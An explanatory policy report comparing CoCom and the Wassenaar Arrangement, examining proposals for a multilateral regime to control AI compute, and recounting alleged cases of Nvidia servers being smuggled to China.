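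Members promise to control everything on two common lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use items. The founding document names no target. Members are meant to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology, and each judges for itself which buyers might cause one. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes an informal understanding that exports to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea needed special care, but Russia's representative told the auditors that Russia considered Iran a "normal country".

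Each member has "sole responsibility" for approving or refusing its exports. Members' main obligation to each other is to share information, and how much they must share depends on the item. For ordinary items on the dual-use list, they report only their refusals, as totals, twice a year. For sensitive items, which are listed in an annex, they report each refusal within 60 days, normally with the buyer's name and address. They also report approvals of sensitive items twice a year, but only by type, quantity and country, so the other members don't learn who the buyers were.

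Members may also undercut each other by approving sales that another member has refused. If the item is sensitive and the other member refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years, the approving government must tell all the other members within 60 days. A government that licenses a machine on 1 June can therefore wait until 31 July to report it, and by then the machine may already be running in the buyer's factory.

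These reports cover only exports to non-members. Since Russia is a member, other members do not have to report selling it a sensitive item or refusing to.

| Rule | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 16 allies | 42 states, including Russia |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | None named |
| Changing the list | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
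| Selling a listed item | Embargoed items needed an exception, which any member could block | Each member decides alone |
| Notice to other members | Before the sale, if a government asked for an exception | After the decision, and with details only for sensitive items |
| Selling what others have refused | Against the rules unless a government declared a national interest exception | Allowed, but a member must report it if the item is sensitive |
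| Legal force | No treaty | No treaty |
| Punishing firms | Left to each government | Left to each government |

Wassenaar reduced the leakage through non-member countries that CoCom never stopped. Washington once had to negotiate side deals with Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and South Korea, which now control the same items as the other members. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, Taiwan, Singapore and Israel apply similar lists without being members.

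CoCom's exceptions procedure also disappeared, but only because there was no longer a common embargo to make exceptions to. Sales that once needed the committee's consent now need only a national licence. Firms' incentives changed little, since each government still sets its own penalties and decides how hard to look for offenders.

### Chipmaking equipment for China

GAO concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to buy chipmaking equipment, mainly because the United States was the only member that thought the purchases a cause for concern. Foreign companies had built or co-owned all eight of China's newest major plants and equipped them with imported machines. In 1986 Chinese chip factories were seven to ten years behind American ones. By 2002 the gap was two years or less, according to GAO.

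In May 1998 the US government refused to let Emcore, a New Jersey company, sell a deposition machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute because officials feared the institute would put it to military use. Such machines grow thin layers of crystal from gases, and manufacturers can use them to make chips for missiles and satellites. Aixtron, a German company, then sold the institute an equivalent machine. The US government formally protested to Germany, as it did several times over such sales, but Germany had broken no Wassenaar rule by allowing this one.

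This was also the only type of chipmaking equipment whose approved exports members had to report. They shared no export information for 97% of the electronics items on the list. The Aixtron sale therefore went through in the part of the list where Wassenaar's reporting was strongest.

Slow licensing could have the same effect as a refusal. In 2001 a Shanghai chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, ordered a chip-patterning machine from ETEC, a Californian firm. The American licence took so long that the buyer cancelled and bought from Micronic, a Swedish firm, instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to the same customer.

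GAO found limited evidence of such losses. The industry's trade association named six lost sales, and GAO could verify two, which went to Aixtron and Micronic. GAO's auditors also saw a Beijing institute using two gases that the United States had refused to sell it. A member of the institute's staff said the gases came from European and Japanese companies, but GAO did not check this. The Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting the same chemicals to China, so the gases could have been smuggled or lawfully sold by foreign companies.

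A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that the only realistic way to relieve the pressure on governments to approve sales was a "no undercut" rule, under which members would refuse any export that another member had recently refused. The rule would have stopped the Aixtron sale but probably not many others, because it has no effect until some member refuses. Between 1997 and 2000, the US government reviewed applications to sell China nearly $1.6 billion of chipmaking equipment and materials, and refused at most 0.5% by value, or about $8 million.

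That figure probably understates how much trade the US government wanted to block. Some exporters may not have applied because they expected a refusal, and officials may have seen little point in refusing a machine that Germany or Japan would sell. The refusal rate was also higher by number of applications. The government approved 64.6% of equipment applications and returned 26.1% without a decision, which leaves about 9% refused.

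American policy was also confused. Officials told GAO that they tried to keep China at least two generations behind the best commercial factories, yet the United States, like Japan and European countries, had licensed machines that brought it closer than that. Three departments denied that such a policy existed, although the Commerce Department's own comments described it as the practice for certain exports. Since 1987, nobody had studied whether other countries could supply the equipment. Many licences limited what the buyer could make with a machine, but American officials had not checked any chipmaking machines in China for five years.

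CoCom's veto might not have produced a stricter result. If chipmaking equipment had remained under embargo, Washington could have blocked Aixtron. But CoCom had been loosening its rules on China since 1985, and members that saw no threat from Chinese chip factories would have pressed to take the equipment off the list.

The military value of the sales is also uncertain. China could already make chips that were, in feature size, at least four generations ahead of the processor in the American F-22 fighter. The defence experts GAO consulted thought this would help China build better weapons, but they noted that its arms industry had trouble making complex systems work together; the Soviet Union, too, had found it easier to get equipment than to use it well.

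### Surveillance software

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list. One was equipment for monitoring internet traffic. The other was tools for creating, delivering and controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a device's defences to copy its data or make it run someone else's instructions. Members did not list the intrusion software itself, since a victim who carried an infected laptop abroad would then have been exporting a controlled item.

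Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold such a system to police forces and intelligence services. After the European Union adopted the new controls at the end of 2014, Italy gave the company a global licence, which let it sell to dozens of countries without applying separately for each. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files. The company's customers had included security agencies in Sudan and Ethiopia, although those sales began before the control took effect. Italy withdrew the global licence in 2016 and told the company to apply separately for each sale outside the European Union.

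The list covered the product, so the company needed a licence, but that was all the list could do in this case. The Italian government had to decide which customers were acceptable, and it made that decision once, for dozens of countries. Until the leak, other governments and the public had little means of questioning it.

Security researchers objected to the wording for a different reason. The entry also covered the know-how for developing intrusion software. To show that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes code that exploits it and sends the code to the manufacturer, who may be abroad. That code can do what the definition describes. Researchers feared that they would need a licence to report a flaw, and that companies could not share details of an ongoing attack with their own foreign offices.

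Some of these fears rested on broad readings of the text, and governments said they did not want to license ordinary research, but researchers who risked prosecution had good reason to want a written exemption. The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and shelved it after receiving more than 200 comments, most of them critical. In December 2017 Wassenaar's members exempted reports of flaws and responses to attacks from the control on know-how. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the United States agreed to the original entry.

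Countries can therefore apply the same agreed list entry quite differently. Italy controlled the technology early but licensed it broadly, while the United States did not apply the new entry for years.

### Russia's hold on the list

Any Wassenaar member can block a change to the control list. In 2001 most members favoured ending controls on general-purpose microprocessors and greatly relaxing those on computers, according to U.S. *House Document 107-235*, but they could not reach consensus, so the controls stayed in place. GAO's *Nonproliferation* warned in 2002 that in every export control regime, the same rule let a single member hold up reform.

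Since 2022 that member has usually been Russia. It reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies (Brockmann and Héau, *The multilateral export control regimes*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2023). In 2023 the Netherlands planned to propose new entries for advanced chipmaking equipment, but the responsible Dutch minister thought agreement was unlikely and that Russia might block it. The European Commission (2025) also blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes members had agreed.

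Outsiders cannot check these accounts well, because members' discussions are confidential and most public information comes from Western officials. Russia is also only part of the problem. Brockmann and Héau point out technology moves so fast that a control-list entry may be partly out of date before members agree on it, and CSIS notes that adding a new technology can take up to three years.

Members have continued to make minor changes to the control lists. At the December 2025 plenary, they revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The chair's summary lists no new entry for quantum computers or advanced chips. In August 2026, the head of the secretariat told a conference that the arrangement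 still had 42 members and updated its lists every year (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*, 2026). South Korea was due to chair the next plenary in Vienna in December 2026.

### Wassenaar minus one

Members that wanted controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment began to adopt their own. France did so in February 2024, Britain in March and Canada in June. Germany, Italy, Spain, Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands also have national lists, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, and the lists can differ in wording and coverage.

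Such differences matter a great deal inside the European Union because goods move freely between members, so a company can ship a machine from a country that controls it to one that does not, and export it from there. EU law partly deals with this by letting one member require a licence for items on another's national list, but each government still has to choose to use this power. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reported that the European Commission published a compilation of the lists in July 2026 to help governments use it.

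The United States used a licensing exemption to encourage other countries to match its export controls. In September 2024 it tightened its controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some other technologies, but exempted exports to countries with equivalent controls. CSIS counted eleven countries, nine of them in Europe, that had adopted or announced such controls. The exemption covered 24 technologies, and not every country qualified for each. It gives governments a reason to tighten their rules, because matching an American control spares their firms the wait for an American licence.

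"Wassenaar minus one" is the name for a more general solution, in which the other 41 members would go ahead without Russia. American and European officials discussed it in January 2024. CSIS describes three ways to do it:

- Members could expel Russia, but the arrangement has no procedure for this, and a decision would need the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia.
- They could found a new regime. Many countries refer to the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, however, and some European governments fear that a new body would openly target China.
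- They could keep Wassenaar and build parallel controls around it, with exemptions for countries that adopt them.

They have mostly taken the third course. The European Commission can amend the EU's list to match commitments that governments have accepted as members of an export control regime. In May 2025 the EU's governments told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", even though the arrangement as a whole had not adopted them. The Commission then added the items covered by those commitments to the EU list, which applies in all 27 member states.

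The EU did this again in 2026. The additions include some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the patterned masks used to print the most advanced chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The EU published the new list on 19 November, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026). Britain planned similar changes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separates the updates agreed by the regimes from those on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, which Britain made under wider international commitments. The changes were due to take effect on 1 December, according to a later version of the notice, Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

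By late 2026, many members had a second list that Russia could not block. This is better than waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree, but the list only determines which goods need a licence. It doesn't create a no-undercut rule or a common view of China. Germany could have licensed Aixtron just as lawfully under a list agreed without Russia, because its disagreement with the United States was about the Chinese customer.

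### The coalition against Russia

Russia has faced controls much closer to CoCom's. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and 38 other countries adopted similar export controls against it and generally refused licences for military and high-technology goods. Washington exempted partners from some of its extraterritorial rules in return for matching its controls. The main partners also drew up a common list of the goods that Russia most needed for its weapons, including many that Ukraine had found in missiles and drones on the battlefield. By 2024 the list had 50 customs codes, with chips at the top.

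Unusually, the main Western suppliers agreed on whom to target, which goods to control and how to answer licence applications. If disagreement among them had been the main cause of leaks, Russian imports should have collapsed.

An early 2024 study by the Kyiv School of Economics and a group of sanctions experts used records of individual shipments into Russia to trace where each product's manufacturer had its headquarters, where the product was made, and which country it came from last. Russia imported $8.77 billion of battlefield goods from January to October 2023, only 10% less than before the sanctions. Its imports of a wider group of components for military industry fell by 29%, to $22.2 billion.

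Direct sales from coalition countries had largely stopped, but products of companies based there still made up nearly half of the battlefield goods. Many came from factories in Asia, and sellers in China and Hong Kong handled much of the trade. Turkey and the United Arab Emirates were other important transit points. A manufacturer could sell lawfully to a distributor, who sold to another trader, who shipped the goods to Russia.

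In one respect, these figures overstate how much Russia received, because they measure value rather than quantity. Middlemen charge more for forbidden goods, so Russia may pay nearly as much for fewer of them. If average prices rose by 50%, a 10% fall in spending would mean a 40% fall in quantity. Researchers at the Bank of Finland later found that Chinese exporters' prices to Russia for goods under Western controls rose 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Some of the increase could reflect a shift to better products, but a difference that large suggests the controls made Russia pay much more.

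The same customs code can cover a chip for a missile and one for a washing machine, so the study's totals include civilian goods. They may also miss shipments that smugglers declared as something else. The study shows that large amounts of controlled types of goods still reached Russia, but not what share went into weapons.

The coalition's experience suggests that a common policy of denial is worth having but is not enough when distributors can sell the goods almost anywhere. A missile needs only a few ordinary chips, which manufacturers make by the million and seldom track after the first sale. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" of weak oversight. A trader who loses a supplier or a bank in one grey-zone country can register a new company in another.

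## What would a multilateral regime for AI compute control?

A multilateral regime for AI compute could control chipmaking tools, chips, servers, data centres, or rented computing time. No such regime exists. The United States has had its own controls since October 2022 and negotiates with other governments one at a time. People who want a broader regime disagree about its purpose. Some want allied suppliers to keep compute from China, while others want China and the United States to accept the same limits.

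### From tools to rented time

Nvidia designs most AI chips and sends the designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company, which prints the circuits onto silicon with machines from ASML in the Netherlands. ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the finest patterns. Each AI chip also needs stacks of fast memory beside it. Assemblers then fit the finished chips into servers, often eight at a time, and data-centre operators link thousands of them together.

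| Stage | Main firms |
|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | ASML (Netherlands), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials and Lam Research (United States) |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with design software from Cadence and Synopsys (all United States) |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Servers | Dell and Supermicro (United States), Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan) |
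| Data centres and rented computing time | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States), and many smaller companies |

Controls at different stages take effect at different speeds. A ban on selling lithography machines, which print the circuits, can hold back a country's chip production for years but doesn't affect the chips the country already has. A ban on renting out computing time can take effect the same day if the data centre's operator knows who its customers are.

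### Compute and machine tools

Fewer firms can make advanced AI chips than could make the machine tools CoCom tried to control, but chips are much harder to track once they leave the factory.

In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union could buy machines for making propellers from Japan or France, whereas today only a Dutch company can supply extreme ultraviolet machines. This concentration makes leakage harder, because controls by a few governments could cover the top of the supply chain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats concentration as the one condition that favours cooperation as much now as it did during the Cold War. But a single failure at a firm like TSMC can be very large. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC may have made millions of restricted AI chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

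A regime could easily record every chip that leaves TSMC, but an inspector would have more trouble finding a thousand of them later than finding a two-storey milling machine. CoCom often failed to track goods after they left the manufacturer, according to ChinaTalk. Chip smugglers do have to move far more units, though, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, while a shipyard can cut propellers with one machine.

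Chips are also easier to smuggle than machine tools because they are worth far more for their weight. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about $500,000, or $31,000 each. If a card carrying one H100 weighs two kilograms, it is worth about $15,000 per kilogram. Toshiba Machine's nine-axis machines cost about $40 per kilogram, or $140 in today's money. Ten thousand of the cards would weigh 20 tonnes, at most a fifth as much as one of those machines. Nvidia's newest chips are less convenient to smuggle because Nvidia often sells them in complete racks that weigh over a tonne.

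Chips go out of date quickly, which makes it harder for a barred buyer to keep up through leaks. A buyer who depends on smuggled chips needs a new supply every few years, whereas the Leningrad shipyard could use the same milling machine for decades. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that American data centres were already retiring the H200 in early 2026, just as Washington was allowing its sale to China. However, an AI model can still be used after the chips that trained it are out of date.

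Many weaker chips can replace a few powerful ones, so a limit on each chip's performance leaks more easily than a limit on a machine tool. Two-axis machines cannot cut a propeller that needs five axes, however many the buyer has. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. The extra chips raise hardware and electricity costs, but Chinese firms have been willing to pay.

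Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and argues that AI has outgrown hardware controls. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. This is good evidence that better methods can make up for some missing chips, but chips still matter because a company with the same methods and more chips could do more. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

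China can also make some of its own AI chips. Its largest chipmaker, SMIC, has produced fairly advanced ones with older ASML lithography machines, which Chinese firms stockpiled after the US announced its controls but before its partners announced theirs. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the 2026 licensing policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make that year. Domestic production reduces the need to smuggle chips. It also makes leaks of chipmaking tools more harmful, since one lithography machine can print chips for years.

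Finally, customers can use chips remotely, which makes leakage easier. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Malaysia, whereas a shipyard needs its milling machine on site. Once someone notices this leak, it is at least easier to stop than the leak of milling machines to Leningrad, because Japan could not recall the machines. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already meter their customers' use and can cut them off.

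### American controls since 2022

*Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the American controls up to August 2025. The later entries in this chronology come from Tang and Tran and from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of advanced chipmaking equipment |
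| October 2023 | Tightened the limits after Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, required licences for 43 more countries, and added several dozen chipmaking tools and materials |
| December 2024 | Added fast memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment, and claimed control over more foreign-made goods that depend on American technology |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide |
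| April 2025 | Restricted the H20, another weakened chip for China |
| May 2025 | Abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals |
| January 2026 | Began to license H200 sales to China case by case, up to half the volume of equivalent American sales and with a 25% tariff |
| November 2026 | Required licences for data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore |

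The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued days before leaving office, came closest to a worldwide system, though the United States wrote it alone. According to Kharon, it divided the world into three tiers. Close allies could have bought chips fairly freely, most other countries would have faced limits on how many they could buy, and countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the rule would also have been the first export control on model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without repeating the training.

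Nvidia opposed the rule, and the Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Kirkland & Ellis (2025) noted that the earlier controls stayed in force. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), BIS stopped enforcing the rule at once but did not formally repeal it until late 2026.

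These reversals make it harder for other governments to cooperate. Chatham House points out that the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan have to plan their industries around American policy. A government that persuades its companies to give up Chinese orders looks foolish if Washington then licenses similar sales by Nvidia.

### A regime of suppliers

Wolf and Weinstein called their proposed regime "COCOM's daughter". Its members, a core group of "techno-democracies", would agree on which goods, customers and uses to control. The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do this well because Russia is a member and there is no agreed target.

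Each member would have to give itself the legal power to restrict exports to a particular country, such as China, and hire enough specialists to enforce the rules. In return, members would remove most export restrictions on trade with each other, and the United States would stop applying most of its extraterritorial controls to exports from other members. Wolf and Weinstein suggested that the first joint control on China be a ban on exporting unlisted goods to military users. Wolf repeated the call for a new regime in testimony to a Senate committee in February 2023, excerpted as *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*.

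Besides AI compute, the proposal covers human rights abuses, supply chain security, and China's efforts to dominate important technologies. A version limited to compute would need at least the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, since their companies control the early stages of production.

Lind and Mastanduno advise Washington against a formal regime. It would force countries to choose publicly between the United States and China, which is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members kept the committee informal and secret even though trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of their total trade. China can also retaliate by withholding minerals that chipmakers need. If South Korea declined to join, Washington would probably threaten South Korean companies with sanctions. Lind and Mastanduno also expect a formal regime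 to tempt American leaders to use export controls for goals other than security, which would make agreement harder.

The objection about choosing sides is strong, but it also applies to the present arrangement. The United States already uses extraterritorial controls to press its partners to restrict sales to China, and Wolf and Weinstein's regime would at least offer them relief from those controls. The concern about wider goals is a good reason to keep a regime narrow, and Wolf and Weinstein expect that pursuing all their aims at once would fail. But even a regime for compute alone would have trouble staying narrow, because a weapons laboratory, a hospital and an online shop can all use the same chips.

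### An agreement that includes China

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted a treaty with a different purpose. It would stop every country, including the United States, from building AI much more capable than people, because they believe such AI would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with present methods. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also proposed a worldwide limit.

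The MIRI draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no permission. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

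To enforce the limits, governments would have to find existing chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. They would also track new chips from the factory. In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would initially run the agreement together and decide unanimously. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run in the monitored range. The two rivals could each block a decision, as CoCom's allied members could.

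A rough calculation shows why the draft sets the limit on unmonitored clusters so low. Suppose each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its theoretical maximum. A cluster of 16 would reach 10²² operations in two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,600, costing about $50 million, could reach 10²⁴ in two weeks. Developers can also divide a job among several clusters. Experts consulted by Tang and Tran thought that if a job could run on ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower.

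Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. The United States would lose its lead in AI, and inspections could expose secrets. The treaty might also come too late. The draft mainly restricts training, and Scher and colleagues say that if AI systems could already do much of the work of improving AI, governments would need more intrusive controls on how people use existing models.

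In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies warned in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" such research. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatures and the support of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted, or propose a limit on compute. It does not mention chips either, though the tools it requests could include ways to count and monitor them.

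Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would not limit compute either. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. A developer could meet all four aims with any number of chips. Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, to agree on the compact in 2027.

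In September 2026 every G20 member, including China and Russia, backed an American plan for light regulation of AI, as The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported. The United States and China can therefore sign the same text on AI. But the agreement favours existing regulators over new ones, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026), while a compute treaty would need a powerful new inspectorate.

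### What would count as a leak?

A supplier regime would try to keep compute from China, while the MIRI draft would try to keep large amounts of compute from escaping inspection anywhere. The same event could therefore be a leak under one and permitted under the other:

| Event | Supplier regime against China | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company secretly imports 1,600 H100s | Leak | Leak, if it keeps them outside a monitored facility |
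| A Chinese company rents chips in a monitored Malaysian data centre for permitted work | Leak, if the regime bars the company from using them | No leak |
| An American company hides 1,600 H100s | No leak | Leak |
| A Chinese factory makes AI chips and does not report them | No leak, but the controls deny China less | Leak |
| A trader sends chips to a country outside the agreement | Leak, if they go on to China | Leak, if the sale lacks approval |

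Treaty members would still use export controls to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join, so they would face some of CoCom's problems with outside suppliers and middlemen.

The treaty could also fail with less leakage than a supplier regime. Suppose the world has ten million AI chips and 1% of them leak. If all 100,000 went to China, a supplier regime could still preserve a large American lead. Under the treaty, the same number of hidden chips could form more than 60 clusters of 1,600, each able to reach the forbidden level of training in two weeks. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that governments must find existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of chips outside inspection, not their share of the total.

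That dangerous number would fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability level falls by two-thirds each year. To provide the same protection, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two. By the third year even a single H100 would exceed it, which is why the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training.

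## How do smuggled AI chips reach China?

In known cases, smuggled AI chips usually reached China inside servers that a company in another country had bought openly from an ordinary supplier. The purchase looked lawful because, until November 2026, a supplier needed no licence to sell advanced chips to a non-Chinese company in Malaysia or Singapore, but sending the servers on to China was a crime. American prosecutors have described this route in most detail in a case over about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, though only one of the four people charged has admitted guilt. Smuggled chips may have supplied about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025, but the share could be from a fifth to more than half.

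### Servers for "Company-1"

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Wally Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, Steven Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun was an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the scheme they allegedly ran.

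Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, then shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and on to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents led Super Micro's own staff to believe that Company-1 was the end user.

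Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that "most" of them went to China, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. The indictment's only figure for shipments to China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for such sales from 15 May, which may explain why these shipments were rushed.

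Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as Company-1's orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

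The real servers had allegedly gone to China by the time of an audit in August 2025. The defendants filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas, and the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In December the Commerce Department planned its own inspection. The day before the visit, a surveillance camera filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

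These checks were stricter than the signed promises CoCom relied on because they included in-person inspections. But an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels cannot tell a server from a good replica. Switching on a few machines would have exposed the deception, as would chips that reported their own location.

### Megaspeed's alleged part

A second indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026, added Sam Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant and connected the case to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that Shao used his own companies as a front to order servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some of them with ties to the Chinese military, and that he coordinated the shipments. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech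 executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

Shao and Liaw knew each other by January 2025, when both visited a manufacturer's office in California. A photograph of the visit appears in the indictment and in The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) summarizes the indictment and other news reports on what allegedly followed. In late February, Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the checks. Liaw asked him to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company instead, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. In July,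 a month after Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed, Liaw urged Shao to order another 256 servers quickly.

If this account is right, the hold failed because it applied only to a name, and the compliance staff had to start again with a buyer they knew nothing about.

Megaspeed and Company-1 appear to be different companies. Earlier reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, another server company. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, but Nvidia's records of the equipment at Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The other 50,000 are not necessarily in China. Some may have been in storage, in transit, or at sites that Nvidia had not catalogued.

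Megaspeed has said it runs a lawful business and is conducting an internal inquiry. Huang told senators in December that Nvidia had no evidence of its own that Megaspeed had diverted chips, and that Nvidia had blacklisted the company for refusing to open some boxes. He also said diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened at the level of its "customer's customer's customer". Huang has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which is one reason people have asked how much he knew. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

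### What the courts have settled

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

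Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Super Micro says the three people charged in March deceived it and broke its policies. It has cut ties with them, and its independent directors are investigating.

Sun's plea is good evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but weaker evidence against Liaw, because Sun may hope for a shorter sentence in return for his help and no jury has yet tested his account. The allegations about Megaspeed, made in December, are even more recent.

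### Other routes

The other known cases are smaller, but most rely on the same methods. The sizes of the Tampa, Houston and Singapore cases below come from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a chip-smuggling study by the American research institute Epoch AI. The Los Angeles case comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

| Case | Route | Size | Method | Legal status |
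|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly diverted in a few weeks | Pass-through buyer, unmarked boxes, replicas | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives |
| Greg Lui, Los Angeles | United States, third countries, China | Over $300 million | False paperwork | Arrested and charged in October 2026 |
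| Janford Realtor, Tampa | United States to China | 400 older A100 chips | Property company with no completed property deals acted as buyer | US charges |
| Hao Global, Houston | United States to China | 1,776 H100s | A warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN" | Plea deal |
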